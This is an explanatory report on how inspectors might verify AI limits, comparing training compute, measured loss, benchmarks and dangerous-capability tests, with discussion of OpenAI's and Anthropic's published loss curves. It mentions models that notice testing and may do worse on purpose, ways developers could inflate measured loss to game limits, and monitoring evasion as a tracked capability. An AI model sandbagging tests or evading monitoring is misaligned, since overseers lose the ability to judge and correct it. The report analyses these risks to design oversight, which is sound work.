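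Another answer is to slow the improvement in algorithms. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 combines limits on training compute with a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If such a ban worked, the cap could fall more slowly and inspectors could keep looking for large clusters. But research is harder to detect than a data centre, because a small team can test an idea on a few chips. Inspectors would need interviews, whistleblowers or access to company records to find out what the team was studying.

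Plan A, a proposal for an internationally monitored pause, would instead require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. As backslashN summarises the reasoning, publication would be safe as long as inspectors watched every cluster large enough to use the advances. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that argument. In a reply to backslashN, 2001zhaozhao concluded that covert projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long. Publication would give those projects better methods, though it would also help inspectors judge how far to lower the cap.

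A limit on the total number of chips would indirectly restrict research, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on each training run would still let them run as many small experiments as they like. The production quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would limit experiments, training and inference together. The quotas would not affect chips that countries already own, so an inspector would still have to find those chips and check what they were being used for.

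## Would measured loss or direct tests tell more than compute?

An inspector would learn more about the quality of a model's pretraining from measured loss than from compute, because loss reflects the developer's data and methods. But it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which account for much of the recent progress. Tests of the finished model do measure those gains, and a test aimed at one danger gives direct evidence about that danger. However, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do.

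OpenAI and Anthropic argued over the value of loss in late 2026, and both published figures that AI companies rarely share.

### Two loss curves

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses for the company's models on 22 November. He argues that training a language model is equivalent to training a compressor, a program that stores data in less space. A compressor gives likely tokens shorter codes than unlikely ones. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so a model with lower loss can store the same text in fewer bits. Pachocki thinks developers' other methods mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from this process.

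OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later OpenAI models have gone below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

OpenAI would need less than five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. It would need almost three years at the pace of earlier years.

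The recent rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and may then have solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little test text.

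Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic measured loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A lower loss for a Claude model than for a GPT model doesn't mean the Claude model is better at predicting text.

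### How closely loss followed capability

Epoch AI publishes capability scores for many of the models on OpenAI's curve. The table compares changes in loss with changes in those scores.

| Models compared | Fall in loss | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.08 | 7 points |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 9 points |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | very little | 26 points |

Each 0.01 fall in loss came with a gain of about 0.9 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and of 3.2 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The older scores are too uncertain to show that these rates differ, since GPT-4's true score could be between 115 and 133. But that uncertainty can't explain GPT-5.2's higher score, whose range is 149 to 157. OpenAI's change of tokenizer may hide some improvement in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though probably not enough to account for the 26-point gain.

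Loss and capability also began improving faster at different times. The best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change.

METR researchers suggest that loss and test scores can diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures each prediction separately, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers a test question, so its score depends partly on how well it uses them. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, summarises this hypothesis, which METR published in a note that went through less review than its usual reports. If the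 hypothesis is right, a sudden change in loss need not produce an equally sudden change in test scores.

### Why loss could be a better measure than compute

Loss predicts how DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B compare better than compute does. An inspector who had only the compute figures would expect Llama to be clearly stronger. The two models' nearly equal losses suggest about the same general ability, which is much closer to their actual results, but the losses don't predict DeepSeek-V3's lead in mathematics and programming.

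A limit on loss could also stay the same as methods improve, whereas regulators have to lower a compute cap because developers can reach the same loss with less compute. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for hard tests supports the idea, but only for models trained on the same data.

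Developers can forecast loss before a large run, so a limit on loss could apply in advance, as a compute threshold does. Kaplan accepts that loss is useful in research, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica adds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A model that scores 100% on a benchmark can't improve its score, but its loss can keep falling until it reaches the irreducible level.

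### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In the main passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4.

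Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-character text equally well, each with a total loss of 300 (the sum of the negative logarithms of its predictions). If one tokenizer divides the text into 300 tokens and the other into 400, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. A rule against models with a loss per token below 0.80 would stop the second model and allow the first. OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models a loss of 0.25.

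Agreeing on the test text is harder. Each company now tests on its own code, which it can't show to the others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think a neutral body could fairly easily create a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The body would have to keep the text out of every company's training data, perhaps by collecting newly written text for each measurement. It should also use several kinds of text, because Ivanov found that open models' losses agreed closely on mixtures of web text, code and other material, but not always on single datasets.

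A company that wanted to stay within the limit could also raise its model's measured loss without making the model much less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is infinite when the probability is zero. A single Z in the test text would make the model's average loss infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable.

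Auditors would notice that trick, but a much smaller change would be enough. Suppose a model is almost certain of one unimportant token that makes up 1% of the test text. If its developer trained it to give that token a probability of 1 in 22,000 instead, the loss on that token would rise from almost 0 to about 10, which would raise the average loss by about 0.1. That is more than four years of OpenAI's progress at its pre-2026 rate.

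Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some changes would still be hard to judge, because a company might have good reasons for them, as DeepSeek did when it trained its model to predict several tokens at once.

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a reply to Davidmanheim that a company could easily raise its model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately raising the loss would be easy but thinks most other measures are easier to game. A company can also hide abilities from a benchmark or split a training run to evade a compute limit.

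Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining, such as those that separate GPT-4o from o3. Open models kept improving at about half the usual pace even at a fixed loss. Ivanov concludes from this that a cap on loss would cut the pace by about half at most, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. The effect could be smaller, because companies would probably move people and compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears this shift because reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous way to make progress, according to oaoage. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways to build more capable systems despite the cap.

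Nobody knows which loss marks a dangerous model, either. Pachocki doesn't know what the expected new capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried by this because they think developers should slow down now, whatever the exact danger level. That is a reasonable answer for someone who already wants a slowdown, but it doesn't help an inspector who has measured a loss of 0.72 and wants to know whether the model could help make a weapon.

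A loss limit would also let unused research build up. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a company that respected the limit for two years would have a ninefold efficiency gain ready to use when the limit ended. The company, or anyone who stole its methods, could then advance very quickly. Under a fixed compute cap, developers can use better methods immediately, so less unused research builds up, but models keep improving.

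Larsen and colleagues still judge that the limit would be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". It would gain some time, and companies could improve the rules later. They want a third party to enforce it, which Pachocki doesn't specify, and they would also limit research into better pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute or delays before companies deploy new models.

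Anthropic proposes to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", the two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on measured loss. Anthropic's measures are closer to the dangers it worries about, but they depend much more on tests of finished models.

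### What direct tests add

A test of a finished model measures the combined effect of its training data, pretraining, post-training and tools. Such tests matter most for specific dangers, where general measures are least informative. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss can't show what an AI agent will do when it has access to other software. O'Shei would instead test agents in isolated environments to see whether they complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely.

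Some tests measure something much closer to real harm than others do. The easiest consist of questions about a hazardous subject. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes threat simulations, in which people carry out a safe version of a large part of an attack. For biology, testers might give beginners a sequence of laboratory steps, let only some use the model, and compare success rates. Such tests are slow. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with a similar design, and newer models had replaced the ones they tested by the time the results appeared.

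A success shows that the model can do the task, unless it had seen the answer or found a way to cheat. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes. Even 100 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Someone who can run the model thousands of times and recognise a success could still get one.

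Tests can also underestimate a model if testers don't use it well. Better prompts, better tools and more inference compute can all raise the score, which is why Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and highly optimised setups. Refusals can hide an ability completely, as they did for gpt-oss on questions about biological threats. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. To get closer to the true level, testers need a version without safety filters, enough compute, and ideally permission to train the model further. Even then, a later user may find a better method.

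Failures are even harder to interpret when a model is aware of being tested, because it may behave more carefully than in ordinary use or do worse on purpose. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, look for signs of awareness in the model's reasoning, or train it on correct answers to see whether its score jumps, but none of these methods guarantees that they have found everything. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as loss falls. Loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate, because it is calculated from the probabilities a base model gives to existing text rather than from its performance on a task.

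Tests also become more expensive as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To time someone on a 27-hour task, testers have to pay for more than three working days. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role that companies and governments expected them to play. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and commitments that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability depend on tests that can detect that capability.

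### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Access an inspector needs | What it misses | How rivals could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip counts, power readings and records of the run; satellite images for a rough estimate | Better data and methods, a teacher model's training, most gains from post-training, inference compute | Inspect data centres and chip records without seeing code or data |
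| Loss | The base model's probabilities for unseen text | Reinforcement learning, reasoning, tools, particular strengths | Run the base model on secret text under joint supervision, and audit its training for attempts to inflate the loss |
| General benchmarks | Ordinary use of the finished model | Particular dangers, abilities that the testers didn't bring out | Have a neutral body run new, secret questions |
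| Dangerous-capability tests | The finished model without safety filters, specialist testers and plenty of inference compute | Dangers nobody tests for, hidden abilities, later improvements | Have a trusted body run the tests in a secure facility |

Only compute leaves physical traces that a rival can look for without permission. The other three kinds of evidence all require access to a model, and an inspector has to know it is the right model. A state could present an older model and keep its best one secret.

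Comparing compute with loss could expose some attempts to deceive inspectors about a model. Suppose inspectors have verified a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state then presents a model whose loss is no better than that of well-known models trained with 10^24 FLOP. Either the developer wasted most of its compute, or it inflated the loss, or the model came from another run. The check would catch only large deceptions, because even a tenfold difference in compute changes the loss only slightly.

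Dangerous-capability tests would be the hardest to share. A state would have to let outsiders use a model without its safeguards, and the results could reveal how well that state can attack other countries' computers. The tests may also contain hazardous information or show which attacks the testers consider possible. If a high score triggered restrictions, the owner would have a reason to make the model do badly. To check for this, inspectors would need permission to train the model further, which is the kind of access a rival is least likely to give.
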